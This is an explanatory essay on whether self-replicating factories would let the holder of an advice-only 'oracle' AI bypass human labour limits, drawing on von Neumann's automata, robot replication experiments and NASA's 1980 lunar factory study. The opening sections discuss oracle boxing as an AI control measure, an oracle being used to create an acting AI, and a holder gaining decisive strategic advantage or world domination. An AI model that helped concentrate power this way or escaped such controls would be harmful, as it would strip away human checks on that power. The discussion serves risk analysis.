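# Self-replicating factories as a way for an advice-only AI to bypass the limits of human labour

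## Advice-only AI and the human work it depends on

An advice-only AI, called an oracle in the AI literature, affects the world only by answering questions. Its holder is the person, company or state that asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. An oracle might describe a new kind of power station in full detail, but people would still have to dig the foundations and weld the pipes. It can therefore change the physical world no faster than people carry out its advice.

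A self-replicating factory might reduce this dependence on human labour. It is an automated plant, or more likely a group of plants, whose machines can together produce another such plant or group. John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. If an advice-only AI designed the factory and people built the first one, the AI's holder might get physical results on a scale that no available workforce could deliver. The leading AI models of December 2026 already work as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, so the question concerns an AI that someone has deliberately restricted to advice.

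### Why an oracle looked safer than an AI that acts

The usual definition of an advice-only AI, or oracle, comes from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, published in *Minds and Machines*. They saw no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and worried that a superintelligent system, far more capable than people, would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved considerably harder than expected. Restricting the system to answering questions was a more modest approach, and they concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

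Bostrom, a philosopher, returned to the idea in chapter 10 of the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, Bostrom compared the oracle with two more active designs. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign independently pursues goals that may be long-range. In a remark directly relevant to factories, Bostrom added that an owner who plans to isolate a genie from most of the world might do better to give it less access in the first place and ask for blueprints instead of actions.

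Bostrom also held that each design could more or less emulate the others, so the choice between them affects control but makes little difference to what they could eventually bring about. For example, people could ask an oracle how to design a safe agent, as Steve Byrnes points out in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. An AI restricted to advice can act only through its answers, but the restriction doesn't limit what people build from them.

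The narrow channel is still the attraction. People can read an answer, check it and decline to act on it. They can also keep the machine in isolation, and Arbital's *Oracle* entry notes that writers on the subject often assume such "boxing". Byrnes argued that a rule allowing advanced AI to do nothing except put pixels on a screen would be simple, and that outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying it. (Byrnes added in 2022 that the post has some errors and no longer reflects the author's thinking.)

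*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more technical approach, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and attach probabilities to its answers but have no goals to pursue in the world. The researchers argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting, because even an innocuous goal can give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather power. They recognise that answers can also change events, as when an election forecast sways the vote, so they would have the system predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence.

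Other writers doubt that an AI can answer questions without having goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, including what to learn and which of the countless possible responses to choose. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise treat a question-answering oracle as an agent that acts through text and has less bandwidth for acting. This dispute matters a good deal for whether anyone should trust an oracle's designs, but it does not settle the question about factories, because even a perfectly honest oracle would serve whoever held it. Bostrom's chapter lists the misuse of a working oracle as a separate danger.

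### What the holder stands to gain

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that the first group with a superintelligent oracle would hold immense power. Bostrom later called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its owner to achieve complete world domination. According to a reader's notes on chapter 10, posted under the title *From Superinelligence*, an oracle might give its operator this advantage.

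An impressive weapon, or even a large industrial lead, does not necessarily give a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that the standard depends on the situation, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than destruction, because the dominant party might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

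How much power an answer gives its holder also depends on whether it has a use and how much labour that use requires. A holder can run a useful computer program minutes after receiving it, with almost no labour. Other answers have no obvious use, however reliable they are. Arbital gives the example of a system that could safely report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. The site's contributors could not see how to turn this capability into anything that would save the world. A holder with detailed plans for shipyards, power stations or an arsenal still has to organise a great deal of work to build them.

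### The human execution limit

The human execution limit is the maximum speed at which advice can become physical results, given the available human labour, skill, coordination and consent. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies an idea from economics to such limits. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking in the same way how much greater intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that physical production runs short of workers, because machines and tools can become arbitrarily cheap but nobody can manufacture new workers.

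Suppose a holder receives flawless plans for a thousand nuclear reactors. People would still have to build them. For the two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle, in the American state of Georgia, the Department of Energy estimated up to 9,000 jobs during peak construction and an expected yearly output of more than 17 million megawatt-hours, an average of just under two gigawatts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported close to nine million hours of labour on the site in six months, equivalent to roughly 8,700 people working forty-hour weeks. A thousand reactors would require 500 such sites, which would need about 4.5 million workers if they all reached peak construction together.

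Spreading the work over decades reduces the number of workers needed. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) cites a federal projection of 375,000 jobs to manufacture, build and operate 200 gigawatts of new American nuclear capacity by 2050. Scaled proportionally, five times that capacity would require about 1.9 million jobs. Both figures are crude, since builders would learn from repetition but also run into shortages. They still show that the holder could use fewer workers by accepting a longer wait.

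Hours of labour are also not interchangeable. State monitors at Vogtle judged that the contractor would need roughly 400 more electricians and 700 more pipefitters to meet an accelerated schedule, according to *Plant Vogtle Needs Hundreds More Craft Workers to Meet Schedule* in the construction trade publication ENR. Other employers were also drawing skilled workers away with better pay. One site can solve that problem by raising wages, but five hundred sites would be bidding against one another for the same pipefitters. The American Nuclear Society's *NN Asks* (2026) column calls craft labour the biggest vulnerability in current American plans, which cover a few dozen projects at most, and warns that training must start before companies sign contracts. An advice-only AI could write an excellent welding course, but the trainees would still have to practise.

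Coordination is a separate difficulty, because adding workers does not always increase output. Earlier in the Vogtle project, a new contractor added an estimated 1,300 craft workers, bringing the total to more than 6,000. According to ENR, the monitors testified that production had not increased, and they blamed lower productivity in the workforce.

Good advice would probably help most with manual work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI can guide each of them in real time, improve whole factories and adjust complicated projects as they go. Based on the gaps between average and top performers, they estimate that more productive individuals would raise output about twofold and better-run organisations about threefold. They add another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs, for a total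 of roughly tenfold growth in physical output before human labour reaches its natural limits.

The estimate comes from a self-described rough research note and assumes that an AI could raise nearly everyone to the level of today's best, but it is still useful for the reactor example. The last doubling adds people without making any of them more productive, so it doesn't reduce the number of workers required. The remaining sixfold gain happens only once, but it would cut the peak workforce from 4.5 million to 750,000, a very large improvement from advice alone.

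More or better workers would not remove every delay, because concrete takes time to cure and engineers must finish certain tests before they can begin others. Amodei lists the speed of the outside world among the factors that intelligence cannot simply remove, and therefore expects many projects to have a minimum duration. An oracle could bring projects closer to that minimum by preventing mistakes. The National Academies' *Pathways for New Nuclear Development* (2025), the record of an American workshop, lists unforeseen technical challenges among the causes of delay in nuclear construction, especially in first-of-a-kind plants. Better plans would help with those challenges, but would help less with the other causes it lists, which include workforce constraints, capital costs, supply chains and regulation.

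The need for other people's cooperation is the part of the limit that engineers are most likely to underrate. A thousand reactors need landowners willing to sell, lenders willing to lend, regulators who grant licences, suppliers who accept orders and workers who turn up. Amodei counts nuclear power among the technologies whose impact regulation or misplaced fear has substantially reduced. Whether or not the fear is misplaced, nuclear power shows that a working design can go largely unbuilt. A state can compel some of this cooperation and a rich company can buy some of it, but both have to keep a great many people on their side for years. This is a nuisance for the holder, but it also gives everyone else a check on what the holder can do. A production system that needed few people would weaken that check.

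### Getting round the limit by copying machines

An advice-only AI is easy to copy because it is software, but copying it doesn't relieve a shortage of workers, since all the copies would be advising the same electricians. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, a measure that combines better chips, more chips and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it ten billion times, enough in principle to turn each AI instance running today into more instances than there are people.

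Software can be copied onto existing computers, but copying a machine requires finding the metal, shaping and assembling the parts, and supplying energy throughout. Davidson and Hadshar note that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions. They doubt that individual robots will replicate themselves, and think it more plausible that a set of factories will do so collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

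Such a set is a self-replicating production system, and its appeal to a holder lies in compounding. A workforce that builds ten plants a year needs a century to build a thousand. A system that doubles gets from one unit to 1,024 in ten doublings, whatever the length of each. The argument that this offers a way round the human execution limit rests on five premises:

1. The oracle can supply a complete design for a self-replicating production system, including instructions for building and running it.
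2. People can build the seed, the first working unit of the system, with existing industry.
3. The system can then make nearly all of its next copy without human labour.
4. The system doubles its capacity fast.
5. The holder stays in command of the machines as they multiply.

Each premise could fail while the others held, so the following sections test them one by one. The need for a complete design rules out the most restricted oracles, such as those that answer only yes or no, unless the holder extracts the design one bit at a time. The human execution limit also applies to the seed, because people have to build it. That involves the same kinds of hiring, training, waiting and persuading as building the reactors, so the holder gains only if the seed is a much smaller job than the final project.

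The argument also depends heavily on the word "nearly" in the third premise. If each copy still took a twentieth of the labour that people would otherwise have spent on it, the same workforce could support twenty times as much construction, but further growth would require more workers or more automation. That would transform an economy without making growth unlimited. Speed matters too. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using present American methods would double about once a year. At that rate, the ten doublings would take a decade from the day the seed works, giving rivals that long to respond.

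A self-replicating factory needs something to control it, and the word "oracle" makes this premise the easiest to overlook. An AI that only answers questions cannot run a factory, and the factory is supposed to operate without workers, so something else has to direct the machines minute by minute. If that is another AI, whoever holds the oracle has used an advice-only AI to create one that acts.

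## How a machine can build a copy of itself

A self-replicating production system has to make something as capable as itself, and ordinary manufacturing gives some reason to doubt that any machine can. A bottle factory is far more complicated than a bottle, and a lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts. The mathematician John von Neumann took this doubt seriously in lectures of the late 1940s and then found a way round it. Arthur Burks edited the lectures, together with an unfinished manuscript, as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). (The Von Neumann growth rate, an idea in economics, comes from separate work.)

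### Why a builder seems to need more complexity than its product

Von Neumann observed that two opposite claims both seem obvious. People who look at machine tools conclude that a machine must be more complex than anything it builds, because it must contain a full description of the product and also the rules for carrying out that description. Those who look at living things conclude the opposite, because organisms routinely produce others like themselves and, over evolutionary time, have produced far more elaborate ones.

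One argument for the view from machine tools is that a machine seems to have no room inside it for a complete plan of itself. Von Neumann considered a machine that fills a rectangle on a grid, α squares wide and β squares high. The plan must give the state of every square, which takes αβ numbers, plus six more for the machine's size and position. Each number needs at least one square, plus another for the punctuation mark after it, so the plan fills at least 2αβ + 12 squares. A machine of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 squares, but its plan would need at least 20,012. Enlarging the machine doesn't help, because the plan grows twice as fast. Von Neumann thought many variants of the scheme were possible but knew of none that removed the difficulty directly.

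His indirect solution was to keep the plan outside the machine, as an attachment, and to give the machine a way to copy the plan without interpreting it.

### The constructor, the copier and the controller

The design has three working units, surrounded by an unlimited supply of simple parts. None of the units can reproduce by itself. The constructor, A, can build any machine X from those parts if it receives a description of X, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X). The description is a chain of rigid pieces that works like punched tape, and A uses it up as it builds. The copier, B, makes two copies of any description it receives. The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order, attaches the finished machine to a description and releases the pair.

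The combination can, once somebody attaches a description of the combination:

1. At the start there is one machine with its description: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. C switches on B, which turns the one description into two.
3. C switches on A, which uses up one description and builds a second A + B + C.
4. C ties the remaining description to the new machine and releases them. The new machine now has everything the original had at the start.

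Von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X, and only then chose A + B + C as the X. He argued that this order keeps the procedure from being circular, even though the description covers the units that process it.

The original machine ends step 4 without a description, because it has given its last one to the machine it built. It can't build again, so the number of machines able to reproduce stays at one however long the process runs. Burks noted that B can fix this by making three copies instead of two. The parent then keeps one, and the number of machines able to reproduce doubles each cycle.

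The description therefore has two uses. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it regardless of its contents. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, treats this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. A machine that only copied the description would produce tapes but nothing to read them, while one that only followed it would build a perfect A + B + C with no description, which could not reproduce in turn. Because B copies the tape directly, the tape does not need to contain a description of itself. Adding one would lengthen the tape, which would then need a longer description, and so on without end.

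A machine might instead copy itself by inspection, listing its own parts and connections and building from the list. Von Neumann considered a machine shop that worked this way and thought it came quite close to self-reproduction. He preferred a written description mainly because it does not change while it is being read. Probing an active machine may set off other parts and change the machine. A description on tape is also a simple line of symbols, whereas a machine's parts connect in every direction. He also suspected, but did not prove, that copying an active machine without any description would lead to logical paradoxes.

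The holder of an oracle presumably wants power stations or ships eventually, not only more factories, and the scheme allows for this. Let D be any other machine that A can build from the available parts. If the attached description covers A + B + C + D, every cycle produces a D along with the new copy. Von Neumann's machine is therefore a general manufacturing system, which is a much stronger result than self-copying alone.

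Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. Some of the cell's machinery reads genes to make proteins, and other machinery copies the DNA before the cell divides, whatever the genes encode. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner discussed the parallel in a Web of Stories interview. Lecture notes from Binghamton University quote his warning that the genetic code holds only a description of the machinery that carries it out, not the machinery itself. An oracle's factory design is likewise a description, φ(X), with no constructor to read it, so people have to build the seed.

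### A store of parts and a grid of squares

Von Neumann described self-reproduction in two settings, one much more like a factory than the other. He began with what Burks named the kinematic model, in which a machine floats on a surface among loose parts. Burks reconstructed eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who heard three lectures in June 1948. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a welding device, a cutting device and a "muscle" that contracts when it receives a signal.

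The machine catches parts that bump into it and identifies them by testing. For example, a girder does not pass on a signal, and a muscle shortens. To join two girders, muscles would pull their ends together against a welder, the welder would fuse them, and the muscles would relax. The design remained a sketch, and Burks found no sign that von Neumann had decided even how the muscles would attach and detach.

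The mathematician Stanisław Ulam suggested a grid instead, which would be easier to treat mathematically. This cellular model is an endless sheet of identical squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and responds to its four neighbours. Nothing moves, and a machine is a pattern of states. It builds another by sending signals that switch distant squares from a resting state into the states that the description lists. Von Neumann worked on the manuscript in 1952 and 1953 but never finished the design, and Burks set out how to complete it. *From Idea to Reality* reports a 1955 estimate that the machine and its description would take up about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran a version on a computer until 1995, and that version was somewhat simplified.

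Von Neumann therefore gave a detailed construction only for the grid model, which is less like a factory. Every square of the grid already contains working machinery before the copy reaches it, so reproduction there is like installing a program on computers that somebody has already built. The kinematic model, which he left vague, is closer to what the holder of an oracle would need.

### What the argument proves and what it leaves out

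The construction removes the objection that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. Von Neumann concluded that this limit applies only below some critical size, and that a larger machine can build its equal or something more complex. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds, but said he had no good estimate. His guess and the 200,000 squares count different things, and neither is the number of parts in a real self-replicating factory. Still, both figures are large, which suggests that copying alone requires a large machine, even when the machine doesn't have to make its own parts.

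In practice, the parts would not come ready-made. Von Neumann said that by starting from a list of ready-made parts he had thrown out half of the problem, and that "it may be the more important half". His machines do not mine or refine materials, or make motors or signal relays. He also left energy out of the kinematic model, though he thought of adding a battery later as another kind of part.

Precision is missing too. A square on the grid is either in the right state or it isn't, and a weld in the kinematic model joins exactly the points it should. Real machine tools have tolerances. A slightly worn lathe cuts slightly inaccurate parts for the next lathe, which may then do worse, so a factory that copies itself for many generations would need some way to measure and correct its own errors. (Errors in the description would pass to later copies as well, which matters for keeping control of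 them.)

*From Idea to Reality* points out that the design has no system for maintaining itself and that outside damage could easily disable it. Von Neumann told his audience that nobody could practically imagine a really reliable machine, and that designers could at best keep most failures from being fatal. He planned to start with the logic and add geometry, mechanics, physics and chemistry in later models, but he had barely begun this programme when he died in 1957.

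In 1956 another mathematician, Edward Moore, proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would take their raw materials from air, water and soil and their energy from sunlight, instead of using finished parts. Moore expected chemical engineering to be the hardest problem and thought the project might take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, or several decades and hundreds of millions of dollars if it did not. Laboratory demonstrations of self-replication still use finished parts.

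### What laboratory machines have copied

Von Neumann warned that if the elementary parts are too large and can already do too much, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A good way to judge a demonstration of self-replication is therefore to compare what the builders supplied with what the machine added.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger with the first known physical replicator, from 1957. It consisted of plywood or vulcanite blocks of two shapes, A and B, that could slide along a track but not pass each other. When the Penroses shook the track, loose blocks collided without joining. If the Penroses first added a linked pair, it tilted the blocks that ran into it, and those blocks hooked together in the same order, so an AB pair produced more AB pairs and a BA pair produced more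 BA pairs.

The Penroses supplied the finished blocks, the track and the energy, which came from shaking. The machine copied the order of two blocks, which is one bit of information. Penrose (1959), in *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself*, stressed that the approach used no "prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells". The blocks were indeed much simpler than the parts in any later demonstration, but most of the ingenuity had gone into their shapes. Moore built a set and remarked that readers would appreciate how clever the solution was if they tried to design such shapes themselves.

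Lionel Penrose later devised stacks of blocks with springs, levers, hooks and ratchets. A linked pair of stacks picked up a third stack and then a fourth, which released a hook in the middle and split the group into two pairs. The existing pair serves as a template, and the machines have no separate description or constructor. This allows the mechanism to be small, but it also means that it cannot be programmed to build anything else.

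In 1958 the chemist Homer Jacobson made a similar point with a model railway. Two kinds of specially equipped carriage circulated on a track. A connected pair waiting in a siding detected passing carriages and switched the points to assemble a second pair in the next siding. The carriages already stored the plan, so the pair did not have to copy it. Jacobson called such models "simple assemblies of complex parts" and said that living things were the opposite.

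The description also fits the best-known modern example. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) reported robots made of cubes that could build copies of themselves from more cubes. Peter Weiss, in *Science News*, described each cube as a fist-sized plastic block containing a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, with two halves that swivel against each other. A stack of four bent over, picked up new cubes from two fixed feeding points and piled them into a second stack. According to *Assembly Magazine*, it finished in two and a half minutes and drew its power through the baseplate.

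The robot ran its own program, which was an achievement, but researchers had to put each new cube within its reach. Each cube also came with the complete replication program already inside it, The Engineer reported, so the robot did not copy its own description, the step that von Neumann's argument depends on. Gregory Chirikjian, who also works on self-replicating robots, complained to Weiss that the machine put complex starting materials together in a trivial way. He would have been more impressed by a robot that assembled simpler parts into something more complex. Other researchers were kinder, and Jordan Pollack called the engineering elegant.

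Fixed feeding points make assembly much easier because the robot never has to search for parts. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes how engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made small robotic blocks that joined with powered hooks and could form a correctly ordered chain even though the parts arrived at random. This is closer to von Neumann's floating parts, but again each part was a working robot before it joined.

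*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots built from bars that lengthen, shorten and join by magnets at their ends. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. According to the Financial Times' *Can we make robots that eat other robots?*, it contains two servo motors, a chip, resistors, magnets and batteries. Six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, which made it at least 66.5% faster down a slope.

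In a further experiment, one finished robot helped a flat arrangement of bars become a tetrahedron. This is assisted assembly, and Wyder and colleagues present their work as growth rather than full self-copying. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout the physical experiments, sometimes by starting prepared movement scripts. The researchers also built a course with a ledge and an obstacle to make the folding more likely to succeed. The joints limit a robot's size, because as it gains bars, its weight rises faster than the strength of its magnetic connections. Structures with more than four connectors at one point were also more likely to fail, so a factory would need much stronger joints.

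A project at the MIT Center for Bits and Atoms comes closer to useful construction. MIT News reported in 2022 that the project's assembler robots and the structures they build can be made of the same subunits. In principle, one stock of subunits could supply both the robots and the structures, but something else still has to manufacture them.

The latest demonstration, from October 2026, copies a whole robot. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots built from a single type of hinged module, a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal". To copy the seal, an operator steered the parent towards five loose modules in turn, using commands to step forward, turn left or turn right. Magnets caught each module as the parent reached it. The five new modules then folded up from a flat layout into a second seal, and a programmed sequence of opposing movements pulled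 the two robots apart. The parent kept all its original modules, and the offspring could move when the operator drove it.

Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape and have not yet tested whether an offspring can produce a third generation. They define structural reproduction using a graph of which modules connect to which. Parent and offspring must both match the target graph and have the same number of modules. They note that a matching graph is necessary but not sufficient, because the flat layout and the folded body have the same graph. The definition starts with finished modules, so it does not cover whether the robot made any of them.

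Hod Lipson led the 2005 work at Cornell and co-wrote both Columbia studies. The 2005 robot worked without an operator because its parts arrived at known places. The 2026 robot collected scattered parts, but a person watched and steered it. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the operator with sensors and autonomous control. That looks easier than enabling the robot to make its own motors, which better steering would not do.

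The new seal contained ten servo motors, five batteries, five microcontrollers and fifty magnets, all made in conventional factories. The parent collected the modules and helped put them in order. This kind of replication could save assembly labour, but the population could grow no faster than other factories produced modules. Freitas and Merkle recount that NASA's 1980 study of a self-replicating lunar factory also proposed starting with ready-made subassemblies. In the second stage, the robots would have worked from smaller components such as chips, motors and gears. They would not have built the machines that make the parts until the third stage.

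## How much of itself a factory must be able to make

Von Neumann's machine floated among ready-made girders and muscles, but a real factory has to make its parts or import them. A factory's closure is the share of the materials, parts, energy and control information for its next copy that it supplies itself. A fully closed factory would need only what its site offers, such as soil, air and sunlight. Any other factory depends on somebody outside to keep sending what it can't supply.

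Much of the vocabulary for describing this comes from NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study. A factory has materials closure if it can extract from its surroundings every element needed for a copy of itself, along with any chemicals that the extraction uses up. It has parts closure if it can turn those materials into every component, including the components of the machines that make components. It has energy closure if it can power all this work, which for a growing system includes building the copy's power supply. It has information closure if its own computers can direct the work. A lunar factory that people steered from Earth would lack information closure even if it made all its own parts.

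A factory has qualitative closure for a part if it can make that part, and quantitative closure if it can make enough of them soon enough. (The NASA team treated speed as a separate test, called throughput closure.) A workshop that makes one good ball bearing a week has qualitative closure for ball bearings, but if a copy of the workshop contains a thousand of them, making them will take about 19 years.

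Designers can fill a gap by adding a machine that makes the missing part, but that machine may itself need parts the factory can't make. Suppose a design has a list of 1,000 missing parts, and each new machine adds, on average, half a missing part to the list. The designers then have to add 1,000 machines, then 500, then 250, and so on, for a total of about 2,000. If each machine adds an average of one or more missing parts, the list never ends.

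The NASA team was confident that the list is finite. Existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and the world's industry already makes them all with a finite set of machines. That argument is sound, but the set could be enormous, and the world's industry also depends on human workers. The team admitted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

### NASA's 100-ton seed

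According to Freitas and Merkle, the leaders of the 1980 study had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems, which were controversial. Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, joined the discussions and insisted that somebody address them, so four participants formed a separate team. An earlier NASA working group had shown the advantage of self-replication by imagining 100 tons of equipment landed on the Moon to make a million tons of solar cells. Equipment that only made solar cells would take 6,000 years, while equipment that could also copy itself would take less than 20.

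The team's most detailed design was a circular factory that would start 120 metres across and grow outward. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the ground into basalt slabs for the floor. Mining robots, essentially modified front loaders, would strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to the chemical processing sector. Machinery there would separate the minerals and treat them with hydrofluoric acid to recover metals and other elements.

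The fabrication sector would then cast parts in basalt, iron, aluminium or magnesium, and use lasers to finish those that needed more precision. Robots in the assembly sector would store the parts, fit them together, inspect the results and install the new machines at the factory's edge. A roof of solar cells would cover the whole site and expand with it. The team estimated the mass of each subsystem in the seed as follows.

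| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Helps mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Make the floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, grade and dump soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores, assembles, installs and repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
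| Central computer | Coordinates the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| **Total** | | **63–146** |

The 100-ton target falls inside the total range, and the team concluded that it had at least tentatively demonstrated feasibility. But the team chose the target partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed that much, and partly because some equipment was already close to its minimum practical size, rather than deriving it from the design. The one-year replication time was also a trial value. After a year of unpacking, the seed was supposed to make 100 tons of its own components per working year. The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

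The team gave electronics the least attention. The low estimate of 137 kilograms for the whole fabrication sector cannot include the 3 tons that the team apparently set aside for making electronics, and the team left the method for making them to a separate paper. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the same design at a conference, stressed that it was "intended primarily as a proof of principle".

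### Where the figure of 90 to 96 percent comes from

The 90 to 96 percent closure usually quoted for the lunar factory comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing systems that were not self-replicating. The remaining 4 to 10 percent consisted of what engineers called "vitamin parts", light but hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The NASA team made a separate estimate, which covered chemical elements only. For each element it calculated an extraction ratio, R, the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of product:

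R = (element's share of the product) ÷ (element's share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Copper, for example, makes up about 14.4 parts per million of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, and the team assumed that processing would recover 93 percent of any element. If copper made up 1 percent of the factory, R would be 0.01 ÷ (0.0000144 × 0.93), or about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Aluminium makes up 6.8 percent of the soil, so a factory that was one-tenth aluminium would need only 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply it. The factory can extract several elements from the same soil, so the element that requires the most soil determines how much it has to dig.

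The team found that a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for full materials closure. The lunar design, which used only 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms. Both could pass 90 percent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. A 100-ton copy would therefore need at most 1,400 tons of soil for the first 90 percent, but full closure would take 4,500 tons with the simpler mix and almost 300,000 tons with the industrial one.

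The team therefore suggested that it might be more economical to settle for 90 to 95 percent and import the rest. This would mean importing 5 to 10 tons per copy, compared with 4 tons at the upper end of the earlier studies. However, a factory that can extract enough silicon for a chip may still be unable to make the chip, so neither figure shows how many of its own parts the lunar factory could have made. The team thought that full closure was possible in principle, after many rounds of redesign. Frosch left NASA in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that the new leadership chose not to fund the plan.

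### What the missing few percent do to growth

If a factory has mass M and closure c, each copy needs (1 − c)M of imports. A 100-ton factory with 96 percent closure needs 4 tons, which one large lorry could deliver. But each time the number of factories doubles, the imports needed for the next doubling also double. Going from 1,024 factories to 2,048 takes 1,024 copies, and therefore 4,096 tons of imports.

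Suppose that each factory can copy itself in a year, but outside suppliers can send only 400 tons of parts a year, enough for 100 copies. After seven doublings, one factory has become 128. The eighth doubling would need 512 tons, more than the suppliers can send, so from then on the system gains 100 factories a year.

| Year | Factories with unlimited imports | Imports needed for the next doubling (tons) | Factories with 400 tons of imports a year |
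|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 128 | 512 | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,024 | 228 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 428 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 1,428 |

A fixed supply of imports eventually turns exponential growth into linear growth. If a factory has a mass of M tons and the system can make a fraction c of that mass (its closure), S tons of imports a year allow at most S ÷ ((1 − c)M) new factories a year. Improving closure from 96 to 98 percent doubles this limit, but the system gets only one extra doubling before it reaches the new limit. To keep growing exponentially, it needs either full closure or imports that also grow exponentially.

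Even linear growth would eventually stop, because imported parts wear out. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, models the equipment of a space settlement as a stock that grows with new production and shrinks as machines retire. If a tenth of the imported parts in the example needed replacing each year, a thousand factories would use all 400 tons on replacements and have nothing left for another copy. The table above ignores wear. In one of Turyshev's cases, a settlement that adds 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year reaches its target size in 9 years without retirement and about 13 with it. If the settlement adds only 1,000 tonnes a year, retirement prevents it from ever reaching that size.

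Mass is also a poor guide to which imports matter. Turyshev points out that structural material cannot replace a missing sensor or catalyst. A factory that makes 99.9 percent of its own weight but has no source of controllers can't produce a working copy.

This is less discouraging for a holder who wants a thousand factories than for one who wants unlimited growth. Going from one factory to 1,024 takes 4,092 tons of imports in total and adds more than 100,000 tons of factory. At 96 percent closure, each ton of imports is enough for 25 tons of new factory, and at 90 percent it is enough for ten. Those ratios overstate the saving in human work, though, because a ton of electronics usually takes far more labour to make than a ton of cast iron.

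### Building from common dirt

One way to improve closure is to design the machines around whatever is plentiful. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed covering deserts with solar panels and colonies of small robots, which they called auxons. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres across and run on electrified ceramic tracks. Some would dig or carry dirt, and others would make parts or assemble them. The population would double every three to six months.

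Ordinary dirt contains most useful metals, but at low concentrations and often bound to oxygen. Industry usually gets aluminium by dissolving its oxide in cryolite, a fluoride that lowers the melting temperature. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, explains that Lackner and Wendt avoided this method because fluoride is rare and could become a bottleneck. They planned to strip the oxygen away with silicon and carbon instead:

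1. Furnaces heat dirt with silicon, which takes oxygen from compounds of iron, magnesium, sodium and potassium and becomes quartz.
2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the quartz, which restores the silicon and produces carbon monoxide. Carbon also frees the aluminium.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to give back the carbon, along with water.
4. Electricity splits the water, which recovers the hydrogen.

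Once someone has supplied the first silicon and carbon, the process makes all its own chemicals, but its furnaces have to reach up to 2,300 °C. Lackner and Wendt thought a system with so much solar power could supply that heat, and Bass reports that industry had already tried the individual reactions, including carbon smelting of aluminium in a pilot plant. Freitas and Merkle are more doubtful, noting that hydrogen could leak from the furnaces and explode in air, and that other studies preferred cooler processes.

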